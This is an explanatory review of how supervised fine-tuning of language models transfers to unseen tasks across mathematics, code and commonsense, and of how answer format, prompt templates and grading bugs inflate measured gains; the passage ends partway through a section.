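# What supervised fine-tuning transfers to unseen tasks, and how researchers trace the transfer inside the network

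## What is supervised fine-tuning, and when is a task unseen?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) means training a language model further on prompts paired with example answers. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a system that answers questions, solves exercises or writes code on request. The examples cover only some tasks, but scores on other tasks often change too, up or down. Researchers call this change transfer, or negative transfer when scores fall. Most experiments on transfer use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Larger models may behave differently, as one of the field's earliest results suggests.

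### The training loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that, over a very large body of text, the token that actually comes next gets a high probability. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because its training text also includes lists of questions.

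SFT keeps this kind of training and changes the text. Each example has a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, and training lowers the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. The prompt supplies context, but its own tokens do not count toward the loss.

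Suppose the prompt asks for 7 × 8 and the given answer has three tokens, "It", "is" and "56". A base model might assign them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.07. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the loss drops to 0.51. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the loss, so it falls from 2.9 to 1.7.

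"It" and "is" count as much toward the loss as "56", so part of any drop in the loss comes from the phrasing of the answers rather than the arithmetic. The loss also measures agreement with one given text. A bare "56" would be just as correct, but the example doesn't train the model to give that answer.

At each training step, an optimiser takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical recent run in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. The model goes through 20,480 mathematics problems eight times in batches of 256, for a total of 640 steps. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and test each one.

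Few teams write the answers by hand. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes two cheaper sources: a stronger model, whose correct solutions serve as targets, and the earlier output of the model being trained. Ren and colleagues used a stronger model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-32B, to write several solutions to each problem, and kept those with the right final answer.

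Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no given solutions. The model being trained writes its own answers, which makes the training text on-policy, and a reward scores them. In Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks each answer, and training raises the expected total reward. For 7 × 8, both "It is 56" and "56" would earn the full reward. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one base model with SFT and, separately, with RL on the same mathematics problems. The SFT targets were a stronger model's solutions, and the RL reward was based on whether the final answer was correct. Researchers disagree about whether SFT transfers less than RL, and that dispute has its own literature.

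### Inside a transformer layer

Training adjusts the parameters of a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position and passes these hidden states through a stack of layers. Each hidden state had 512 numbers in the original model, and 4,096 is common in today's open models. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which is a small neural network.

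An attention head moves information between positions. From each hidden state it computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The weights form the attention matrix. For a text of $m$ tokens it has $m$ rows and $m$ columns, and each row is a distribution over the input positions, as *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) puts it. Models that write from left to right block attention to later tokens, so the rows for a three-token text might read (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The original model ran eight heads side by side in each layer, each with its own learned matrices, and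 Vaswani and colleagues already noticed that different heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks".

The MLP block treats each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to widen it, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original width. The layer adds the outputs of its heads and its MLP block to the hidden state it received. Because these outputs are added, a researcher can switch off one head (called ablation) and measure what the model loses. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into the next-token probabilities used to compute the loss.

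### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every matrix in the network. It produces a complete new copy of the model for each training set, and for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, one copy takes up 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it:

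$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ far smaller than $d or k$. All entries of $B$ start at zero, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a width of 4,096 and $r = 8$. At these settings, a square weight matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while its two LoRA matrices together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP blocks frozen, although the formula applies to any weight matrix. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the four model families they tried.

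That comparison concerned the tasks in the training data. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained twelve base models of about 7 billion parameters on each of ten datasets, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They then mapped the results by the probabilities each model gave to a set of texts. The LoRA and full fine-tuning runs followed almost the same paths on this map. This similarity gives some reason to consider results from the two methods together, though it does not guarantee equal scores on every unseen task.

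### FLAN and T0

The modern question about unseen tasks dates from 2021, when two groups trained models on many tasks phrased as instructions and tested them on types of task left out of training. This form of SFT is called instruction tuning.

For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) gathered 62 existing datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They counted a dataset as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from any cluster it belonged to, so they trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. They also excluded paraphrase datasets from the training of the model tested on inference, because the two tasks are closely related.

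The resulting FLAN models had 137 billion parameters and beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets in the zero-shot setting (no worked examples in the prompt). Training on more task clusters generally raised average performance on the held-out clusters. Removing the instructions from the training prompts substantially lowered held-out performance, so training on many tasks could not account for the whole gain.

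A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. Its developers held out four types of task at once, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. The exceptions, HellaSwag and Winogrande, test commonsense by asking the model to complete a text correctly. FLAN had similar trouble, improving on its base model in only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks.

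Wei and colleagues suggested that instructions add little to sentence-completion tasks because pretraining already teaches models to complete sentences. The T0 developers tested this idea by removing the instructions from the test prompts. The median HellaSwag score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, while the Winogrande score hardly changed. The explanation therefore covers only one of the two failures. The HellaSwag result also shows that prompt wording can distort measurements of a model's ability, since the score rose by 24 points with no change to the model.

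The two groups got different results for smaller models. In Google's FLAN tests, instruction tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks but hurt those of 8 billion and below, perhaps because learning some forty tasks used up a small model's capacity. T0 improved at 11 billion parameters and even at 3 billion, but it started from a different architecture and kind of pretraining, and its prompts were more varied. Neither group isolated these factors, so the FLAN result does not establish a minimum size for transfer.

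### The benchmarks

Later studies report their results on a fairly small set of public tests.

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, collected by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A typical one asks how many clips Natalia sold if 48 friends bought one in April and half as many did in May.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, according to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Many studies use a sample of 500, called MATH500.
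- AIME is a much harder American competition, and studies name the year of the paper they use. Qwen3-14B-Base scores 77.8% on MATH500 and 14.7% on AIME 2024 in the tests of Ren and colleagues.
- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, sets 164 Python programming tasks. A program passes if it gets through all the test cases.
- LiveCodeBench also tests programming, and its maintainers keep adding new problems so that models cannot have met them in pretraining. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reported signs that some models had overfitted to HumanEval.
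- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short description of an everyday scene. The designers of *HellaSwag* (2019) selected wrong endings that fooled the language models of the time.
- Winogrande gives a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it, for instance "Ann lent Beth a coat because _ was cold". People get 94% right, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes, and guessing gets 50%.
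- ARC consists of 7,787 grade-school science questions. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, put those that defeated two simple word-matching programs into a Challenge set.
- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the field reach 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Most studies use its hardest 198 questions, GPQA-Diamond.
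- IFEval checks obedience to instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction.

Researchers score multiple-choice tests in different ways. The T0 developers computed the probability of each option and took the most probable one as the model's answer. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, let each model write freely and then used a program to extract the answer, once with strict rules about the answer's format and once with loose ones.

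### Four degrees of "unseen"

FLAN's rule for calling a task "unseen" was strict, and much later work uses the word more loosely. Test tasks can differ from the training data to at least four degrees, and the same fine-tuned model can be tested at several of them.

| What is new in the test | Fine-tuning data | Test | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the examples | Synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K | GSM8K test set | TinyGSM |
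| The benchmark, within the same subject | Mathematics with long solutions | AIME 2024 | Ren and colleagues |
| The subject | Mathematics with long solutions | LiveCodeBench, GPQA-Diamond | Ren and colleagues |
| The subject | Programming exercises | GSM8K, MATH | Harada and colleagues |
| The kind of behaviour | Mathematics with long solutions | IFEval, refusal of harmful requests | Ren and colleagues |

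Machine learning models are usually tested on new examples of a task they were trained on. *TinyGSM* (2023), for example, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on the GSM8K test set from 44.6% to 68.2% by training it on the same kind of problem. This gain shows that the model learned the task, but not whether it improved at anything else. At the other extreme, a model trained only on mathematics is tested on whether it keeps to a word limit or refuses a dangerous request, neither of which has an obvious connection to skill at mathematics.

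Real pairs do not always fit into one row. Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game in which jack, queen and king all count as 10, then tested them with the same cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. The test changes one rule of a familiar game, so it falls somewhere between new examples and a new task. Huan and colleagues drew some of their training problems from MATH and tested on MATH500, so that test has new examples but is not a new task. Their AIME test is also closer to the training data than it looks, because MATH includes problems from past AIME exams, as *CITER* (2025) notes. Harada and colleagues included questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, in their training data and also used the set as one of their twelve tests, so a gain on that test is weak evidence of transfer.

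Subject labels are also inconsistent, especially for commonsense. Wei and colleagues classified ARC as question answering, while Harada and colleagues classified it as reasoning, along with HellaSwag and Winogrande. Huan and colleagues listed a test of commonsense about time among their "non-reasoning" tasks. The T0 developers sorted by format instead of skill because datasets labeled commonsense range from grade-school science to graduate-level theorems. A claim that training on mathematics does or does not help commonsense therefore depends on which tests the researchers counted as commonsense.

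He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization during Instruction Tuning*, go further and argue that tasks are the wrong unit of analysis, because people draw the boundaries between them and the model receives only tokens. They measured how similar individual training examples were to the test examples, then trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on the same data in different orders. The loss on held-out tasks fell fastest when the most similar examples came first and slowest when they came last. The result comes from one model and concerns loss, which need not track accuracy, but it suggests that two tests in the same row of the table can differ considerably in how similar they are to the training data. He and colleagues also found that performance on held-out tasks improves very early in training.

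All four degrees describe only the fine-tuning data. Pretraining may already have covered the task. The T0 developers point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, so pretraining on them amounts to direct training in question answering. They searched the pretraining text for leaked test data, but for many open models, only the company that built them can run such a search.

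## Which gains carry between mathematics, code and commonsense reasoning?

In controlled experiments on models of up to 14 billion parameters, training on code usually raises mathematics scores, though the size of the gain depends on the model and the code. Training on mathematics raises code scores slightly or leaves them about the same. General instruction data, such as answers to everyday requests, tends to help with both. Results for commonsense reasoning are few and inconsistent.

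### Ten datasets against twelve benchmarks

Harada and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They fine-tuned twelve base models, which handle mainly English, Chinese or Japanese, using ten datasets, all in English. In the main experiments, each run made ten passes over 1,000 random examples from one dataset. Of 1,070 planned models, 1,059 finished training.

The team tested the models on twelve benchmarks. Two cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and two cover programming (HumanEval and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises). Three test factual knowledge. Another three are multiple-choice exams: MMLU (57 subjects), its Japanese translation and a Chinese counterpart. The last two rate the quality of chat answers. The team excluded two of the twelve models from the main results because their test conditions were inconsistent.

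The results form a grid with a row for each dataset and a column for each benchmark. Each cell holds the change from the base model's score, averaged over the ten models. The team then rescaled every column to run from −1 to 1, so the grid shows which datasets did best on a given benchmark but not how many points they added. Equal values in two columns can represent very different gains.

| Training data | Datasets | Effect on the benchmarks |
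|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Alpaca, UltraChat, LIMA | Alpaca and UltraChat raised most scores; LIMA did much less |
| Code | CodeAlpaca, Magicoder | Magicoder raised programming scores and a wider range of others than the mathematics data did |
| Mathematics | MathInstruct, OpenMathInstruct | Marked gains on GSM8K and MATH, fewer elsewhere |
| FLAN | Knowledge, reasoning and comprehension subsets | Lower scores on most benchmarks, except Natural Questions |

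The mathematics sets also contain code, so code alone does not seem to explain Magicoder's broader gains. A language model wrote the OpenMathInstruct solutions with the help of a Python interpreter, and MathInstruct mixes prose solutions with programs.

The losses from FLAN data match what Google saw in its own small models. They may come from the length of the examples rather than their subject matter. Examples in the FLAN knowledge subset average 22 words, against 300 in Magicoder, so a model trained on them may learn to answer in a few words on tests that call for a worked solution. The one exception to the losses, Natural Questions, was in the training data.

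Averages also hide large differences between models. Some improved after training on almost any dataset, while others barely improved at all. Models from the same family, such as Llama 3 and the Chinese and Japanese models built from it, responded similarly. A model's main pretraining language made little difference, and the English training data raised scores on the Chinese and Japanese exams too.

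### What holds from one model to the next

To see how much structure the results share, Harada and colleagues stacked the ten models' grids and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmark columns that account for the most variation. If GSM8K and MATH always rose and fell together, for instance, a single number could describe both. About five combinations accounted for more than 90% of the variance. If the twelve benchmarks had varied independently and by equal amounts, it would have taken eleven.

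Fine-tuning therefore changes scores in a limited number of ways, but a single general ability would not explain them all, because one combination would then have been enough. The number of combinations may also reflect the choice of tests. The team sorted its twelve benchmarks into five categories, so we would expect about five combinations if scores within each category rose and fell together.

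A second analysis asked which relations carry over from one model to another. An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two kinds of relation:

| Model and training data | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, Alpaca | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Model A, Magicoder | +2 | +1 | +5 |
| Model B, Alpaca | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Model B, Magicoder | +6 | +3 | +2 |

In both models, the dataset that helps more with GSM8K also helps more with MATH. However, Alpaca and Magicoder help with different tasks in model A but with the same tasks in model B.

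The real data follow this pattern. Mathematics benchmarks stayed close together in every model, whereas a pair of datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another. This difference between benchmarks and datasets was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test compared pairs of models, and each model belongs to nine pairs, an overlap that makes the p-value lower than it should be.

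Someone choosing training data can therefore treat a gain on GSM8K as a fair sign of a gain on MATH, even in an untested model. But if code data adds a benefit beyond general instruction data in one model, that result needs to be checked in the next. The experiments also used small training sets, although the models trained on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate.

### Which properties of code matter

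Harada and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with suggesting earlier that mixing in code data strengthens logical ability. Harada and colleagues concluded from their own results that code data helps with mathematics, but they did not vary the code itself.

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 experiments on how training on code affects reasoning. They built a dataset of 120,000 coding instructions, spread evenly over ten programming languages, with answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they took 120,000 examples not labeled as coding from a general instruction dataset. They compared four versions of each of 14 models, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters: one without further training, one trained on code, one on natural language, and one on an equal mix of the two.

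Of the four versions, either the code or the mixed one did best on 64% of natural-language tasks, 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks, and all code-generation tasks. One of these two would come out best half the time if all four were equally good, so the result for natural language is modest and the one for mathematics and code understanding is clear. The 86% figure combines mathematics with code understanding, though, and the mixed version also contains natural-language data, so its wins can't be credited to code alone. In a further test on two small Qwen3 models, raising the share of code generally improved scores, and mathematics was the most sensitive to the mixture.

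The team next damaged or rewrote the code in controlled ways and trained on the results. Some edits changed the form of a program, for example by deleting all spaces and line breaks. Others kept the form but changed the wording by renaming variables, replacing keywords with nonsense, or using comments from unrelated programs. Nearly every edit lowered scores compared with intact code. Changes to form lowered them more than changes to wording, especially on mathematics and code tasks.

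The useful part of code's form seems to be its compact, explicit layout of steps, branches and loops, rather than the exact syntax of a programming language. Pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and flowcharts often matched or beat real code on everything except code generation. The team counted both as changes of form, so most of the harm from that group must come from the other edits. Rewriting each program as a numbered list of instructions in plain English generally did worst of all, while misleading comments did surprisingly little damage.

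The choice of programming language mattered less, and most of the gaps between languages were small. With about 12,000 examples per language, Python often led on natural-language tasks, while Java and Rust were often near the top for mathematics.

Code complexity is another candidate. In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured it by the number of independent paths through a program and by the number of logical lines. One dataset contained five solutions to each problem, from the simplest to the most complex, so the code varied while the problems stayed the same. In another, harder problems came with more complex code. Each training set had 8,087 examples, as did the control set of ordinary conversations. The team trained six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks and three broader reasoning benchmarks.

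Fine-tuning on code often raised scores more than fine-tuning on conversation, but not reliably. The same model could improve a good deal with code at one level of complexity, yet stay the same or get worse with code at an adjacent level. Scores tended to peak at moderate complexity.

Twist and colleagues also report that code from a single range of complexity beat a mixture of all ranges in 83% of experiments. If that figure counts the experiments in which the best of the five ranges beat the mixture, it is weaker evidence than it appears. With six equally good training sets and random noise, at least one of the five ranges would beat the mixture five times in six, or 83% of the time. The use of LoRA may also have made the effects smaller, since full fine-tuning did better on demanding mathematics in experiments by Harada and colleagues.

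### Where training on code brings no gain or a loss

An early comparison found less benefit from code in instruction tuning. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compares instruction tuning with and without code on PanGu models of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. Adding code raised scores on some reasoning tasks and lowered them on others, and the paper concludes that code helps general reasoning more in pretraining.

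Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) complicate that conclusion in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They pretrained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone programs. They replaced the removed programs with more of the other data, so the experiment compares the effect of code with that of the data it displaces. Including the programs lowered results on mathematics benchmarks by 14.38% overall. Scores dropped on hard problems, such as those in MATH, but changed little on GSM8K.

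Both versions kept a separate category of text that mixes code with explanations, and Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the benefit usually credited to code to this kind of mixed text. Their experiment concerns pretraining, where every token of code replaces other text. A short round of SFT follows pretraining and replaces none of its text. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the drop in performance in the pretraining experiment is no reason to expect one after SFT.

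Code training can also fail to help on tasks about programs. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models 188 functions in the programming language Haskell and asked for the type of each. For example, a function that takes a whole number and returns true or false has the type Int → Bool. A second version of the test replaced all meaningful names with labels such as f1 and T1, so that models had to rely on the program's logic alone.

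The team compared seven general models with versions specialised in code. On the ordinary test, six of the coding versions scored higher than their general models. The exception was the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 61.17%, compared with 65.96% for the general model. With the names removed, only four coding versions scored higher, one scored the same and two scored lower. One of those two was Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model, where the score fell from 19.68% to 11.17%. All three versions specialised in mathematics improved on both tests, by 2.1 to 7.5 points with names and by 7.4 to 11.7 points without them.

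He and colleagues suspect that training on code teaches models to rely on names, while training on mathematics strengthens deduction. The pattern fits this explanation, but the comparison can't establish it because the companies that released the models each chose their own data, amount of training and methods. A loss of five points also amounts to only nine functions.

### From mathematics to code

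*MathAgent* (Yu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating exercises, includes a better-controlled test of mathematics training. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics datasets of about 1,000 problems each. A single stronger model wrote all the solutions, so the datasets differed mainly in their problems. The team then tested programming with HumanEval.

| Mathematics training set | Average on eight mathematics tests | HumanEval |
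|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.2 | 60.4 |
| NuminaMath | 41.1 | 58.5 |
| Magpie | 41.5 | 60.4 |
| LIMO | 43.2 | 62.2 |
| s1K | 43.0 | 63.4 |
| MathAgent | 45.4 | 64.0 |

Three sets raised the programming score, one left it unchanged and one lowered it. The largest gain was about six more correct programs out of 164 than the base model wrote. For a score near 60% on a test of this length, the standard error is almost four points, which is larger than any of the changes. Testing all versions on the same problems removes only some of this noise.

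The datasets that helped more with mathematics also helped more with programming, except that LIMO and s1K swapped ranks. This pattern is consistent with the better problems teaching something useful for both subjects, though the evidence comes from only five datasets and one model. However, all five datasets slightly lowered scores on MMLU, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, by 1.3 to 2.4 points.

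Another experiment, reported in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), found no transfer between mathematics and code in either direction. Models trained on mathematics failed to generalise to LiveCodeBench, and models trained on code failed on mathematics benchmarks. At least some of these models had no training on ordinary text before they were trained on mathematics or code, yet they still produced coherent solutions in their own subject. The result has limited bearing on ordinary base models, whose pretraining includes both subjects, but it does suggest that a model can learn one subject well without gaining skill in the other.

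The results may be uneven partly because "mathematics" and "code" are poor descriptions of what a model learns. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares two kinds of mathematical training problems: those that share a topic with the test problems but require a different approach, and those that share the approach but not the topic. Training on problems with the same approach led to better transfer in all 40 comparisons, across five base models, even though the problems on the same topic were worded more like the test problems.

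The exercises were all synthetic mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't show that approaches carry over to programming. If they do, a code dataset should help with mathematics to the extent that its programs use similar approaches. That would fit the variation between types of code in the experiments by Waheed and colleagues and by Twist and colleagues.

### Commonsense

Most of the large gains in commonsense reasoning that many papers report after SFT are not transfer. Researchers commonly train models on Commonsense170K, about 170,000 examples from the training sets of eight benchmarks, and then test them on the same eight. *Direction or Magnitude?* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2026) follows this practice and reports 96.3% on HellaSwag and 89.3% on Winogrande for Qwen2.5-7B trained with LoRA.

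The test questions are new, but they come from the same tasks as the training questions and are written in the same style. Wen and colleagues use the scores to compare training methods, which is reasonable. They also write of transfer to mathematics and code, meaning that their method works there too. They trained separate models for those subjects, so the scores don't show whether commonsense training helps with mathematics.

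Most evidence about real transfer comes from research on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) describes the usual setup, in which researchers train a model on code or mathematics and then use HellaSwag, Winogrande and the ARC Challenge set to measure what it has lost. This setup is designed to detect harm, and researchers do not always report improvements in full.

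In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Llama 2 7B's scores on Winogrande and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose after it was trained on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset. The researchers therefore dropped both tests from their measure of forgetting. They kept HellaSwag, OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks) and the two ARC sets, which suggests that scores on these did not improve. The choice makes sense for a study of forgetting, but an average over the remaining tests would make the effect of mathematics training on commonsense reasoning look worse than it was.

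In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), training on a similar mathematics dataset lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score on five tests of general ability from 66.89 to 64.15. A higher learning rate, meaning larger steps in training, worsened the forgetting. Keeping part of the network frozen brought the average back to 66.11 with about the same skill in mathematics, so most of the loss was avoidable. Training on Magicoder caused no such loss. But HellaSwag is only one of the five tests, and the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, unlike the base models in most of the other experiments.

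The remaining evidence is no more specific. Huan and colleagues found that after mathematics-only SFT, scores on their "non-reasoning" tests, including one on commonsense about time, were flat or lower as a group. In the code experiments of Waheed and colleagues, PIQA was the only commonsense test among seven natural-language tasks, so their figure of 64% is little evidence about commonsense in particular. Zhao and colleagues found that standalone programs in pretraining competed with performance on both PIQA and HellaSwag.

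The best evidence for the opposite direction comes from the FLAN reasoning subset, which combines HellaSwag, Winogrande and PIQA with the ARC science questions. In experiments by Harada and colleagues, fine-tuning on FLAN data lowered most scores, and none of the twelve benchmarks tested commonsense reasoning. The short answers in the FLAN data could explain the drop as easily as their subject matter could.

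Small score changes on any of these tests should be interpreted cautiously because, as with T0 on HellaSwag, a test's format alone can change the score. A model that has grown used to writing out solutions could lose a few points without getting worse at commonsense reasoning.

### Subject by subject

The table below gives the size of each effect in percentage points where a study reports it. The evidence ratings are based on the number of models tested, how well the studies were controlled, and how closely they agree.

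| Trained on | Tested on | Direction | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Mathematics | Usually up | Varies with model and type of code; code or mixed data best on 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks | Moderate: three controlled studies with many models (Harada and colleagues, Waheed and colleagues, Twist and colleagues) |
| Mathematics | Code | Level or slightly up | −1.9 to +3.6 on HumanEval | Weak to moderate: one controlled model (Yu and colleagues), with support from released models (He and colleagues, type inference) |
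| General instructions | Mathematics and code | Usually up | Not reported in points | Moderate: ten models, one study (Harada and colleagues) |
| Mathematics | Commonsense | Mixed: Winogrande up in one model, other tests level or down | −2.7 on an average of five tests, one of them HellaSwag | Weak: few models, few separate scores |
| Code | Commonsense | No clear change | Not reported separately | Weak: commonsense is a small part of each average |
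| Commonsense, with science questions | Mathematics and code | Mostly down | Not reported in points | Weak: ten models, but short answers may be the cause (Harada and colleagues) |

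## How much of a gain is answer format or length rather than skill?

Answer format or length can account for anywhere from a few points of a gain to nearly all of it. A benchmark score is the share of answers that a grader marks as correct, and fine-tuning can raise that share without making the model any better at the subject, for example by teaching it to put its answer where the grader checks. The base model's score may also be too low because of a poor prompt, or too high because its pretraining data included the test questions.

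### Finding the answer

A program usually grades mathematics answers by looking for the final answer in an agreed place, such as a box or the last line, and comparing it with the correct one. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that a bug in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing package, caused it to mark only about 70% of reference solutions as correct. Fixing the bug raised the figure to 100%. A bug like this distorts measurements of transfer if fine-tuning changes how a model writes its answers.

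Models also sometimes leave out the answer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. Two runs scored 76.2 and 76.4 on average, and the third scored 68.7. The low-scoring run omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so at least part of the gap in scores probably comes from format.

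### Prompting the base model

Chat models are trained with a template, a set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. Using one with a base model, which has had no such training, can badly hurt its performance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version on MATH500 with and without the template.

| Model | Without template | With template |
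|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Apparent gain from further training | 5.2 | 32.2 |

The apparent gain is six times as large with the template, although the models and questions are the same in both columns. Using one prompt for every model can underrate the base model and so overstate the gain from training.

### One model, nine training sets

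Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, examined side effects of this kind across many pairs of tasks. They trained a separate LoRA on the base model Llama 3.2 3B for each of nine datasets, with 10,000 examples per dataset. Three datasets require written solutions: MetaMath (word problems), Goat (short arithmetic exercises) and Magicoder (code). The other six ask for a label, in tasks on paraphrase detection (PAWS), inference (MNLI), toxic language (a set drawn from the Pile, a text collection) and rating product or film reviews (Flipkart, Amazon and IMDB).

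The team tested every model on all the tasks, with GSM8K in place of MetaMath. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Five of the ten test columns appear here, in percent.

| Trained on | GSM8K | Goat | Magicoder | Flipkart | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 9.78 | 6.36 | 21.55 | 63.55 | 51.45 |
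| MetaMath | 44.96 | 5.40 | 20.50 | 46.10 | 49.65 |
| Goat | 13.42 | 24.65 | 21.65 | 57.85 | 53.00 |
| Magicoder | 19.18 | 8.45 | 29.38 | 70.90 | 51.15 |
| PAWS | 8.57 | 7.75 | 20.75 | 12.10 | 46.80 |
| MNLI | 9.33 | 6.00 | 20.55 | 5.85 | 53.50 |
| Pile toxicity | 12.66 | 8.16 | 21.47 | 83.90 | 51.00 |
| Flipkart | 14.59 | 5.96 | 21.84 | 92.65 | 77.15 |
| Amazon | 12.97 | 9.15 | 22.48 | 39.95 | 69.05 |
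| IMDB | 12.78 | 6.96 | 22.19 | 85.55 | 91.45 |

Fine-tuning on code almost doubled the GSM8K score, from 9.78 to 19.18, while fine-tuning on Goat, an arithmetic dataset, raised it only to 13.42. Even fine-tuning on Flipkart customer reviews raised the score more than Goat did.

Several large gains in the full table only bring a model up to the level of guessing. Half the texts in the toxicity test are toxic, so guessing gets 50%. The base model scored 38.45%, and seven of the eight models trained on other datasets did better, but none exceeded 51.10%. On Flipkart, 81.2% of reviews are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would beat the base model by almost 18 points. The models trained on toxicity and IMDB scored only slightly above 81.2%. The model trained on MNLI scored 5.85%, far below random guessing among three labels, which suggests a tendency to give the wrong label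 more than an inability to read reviews.

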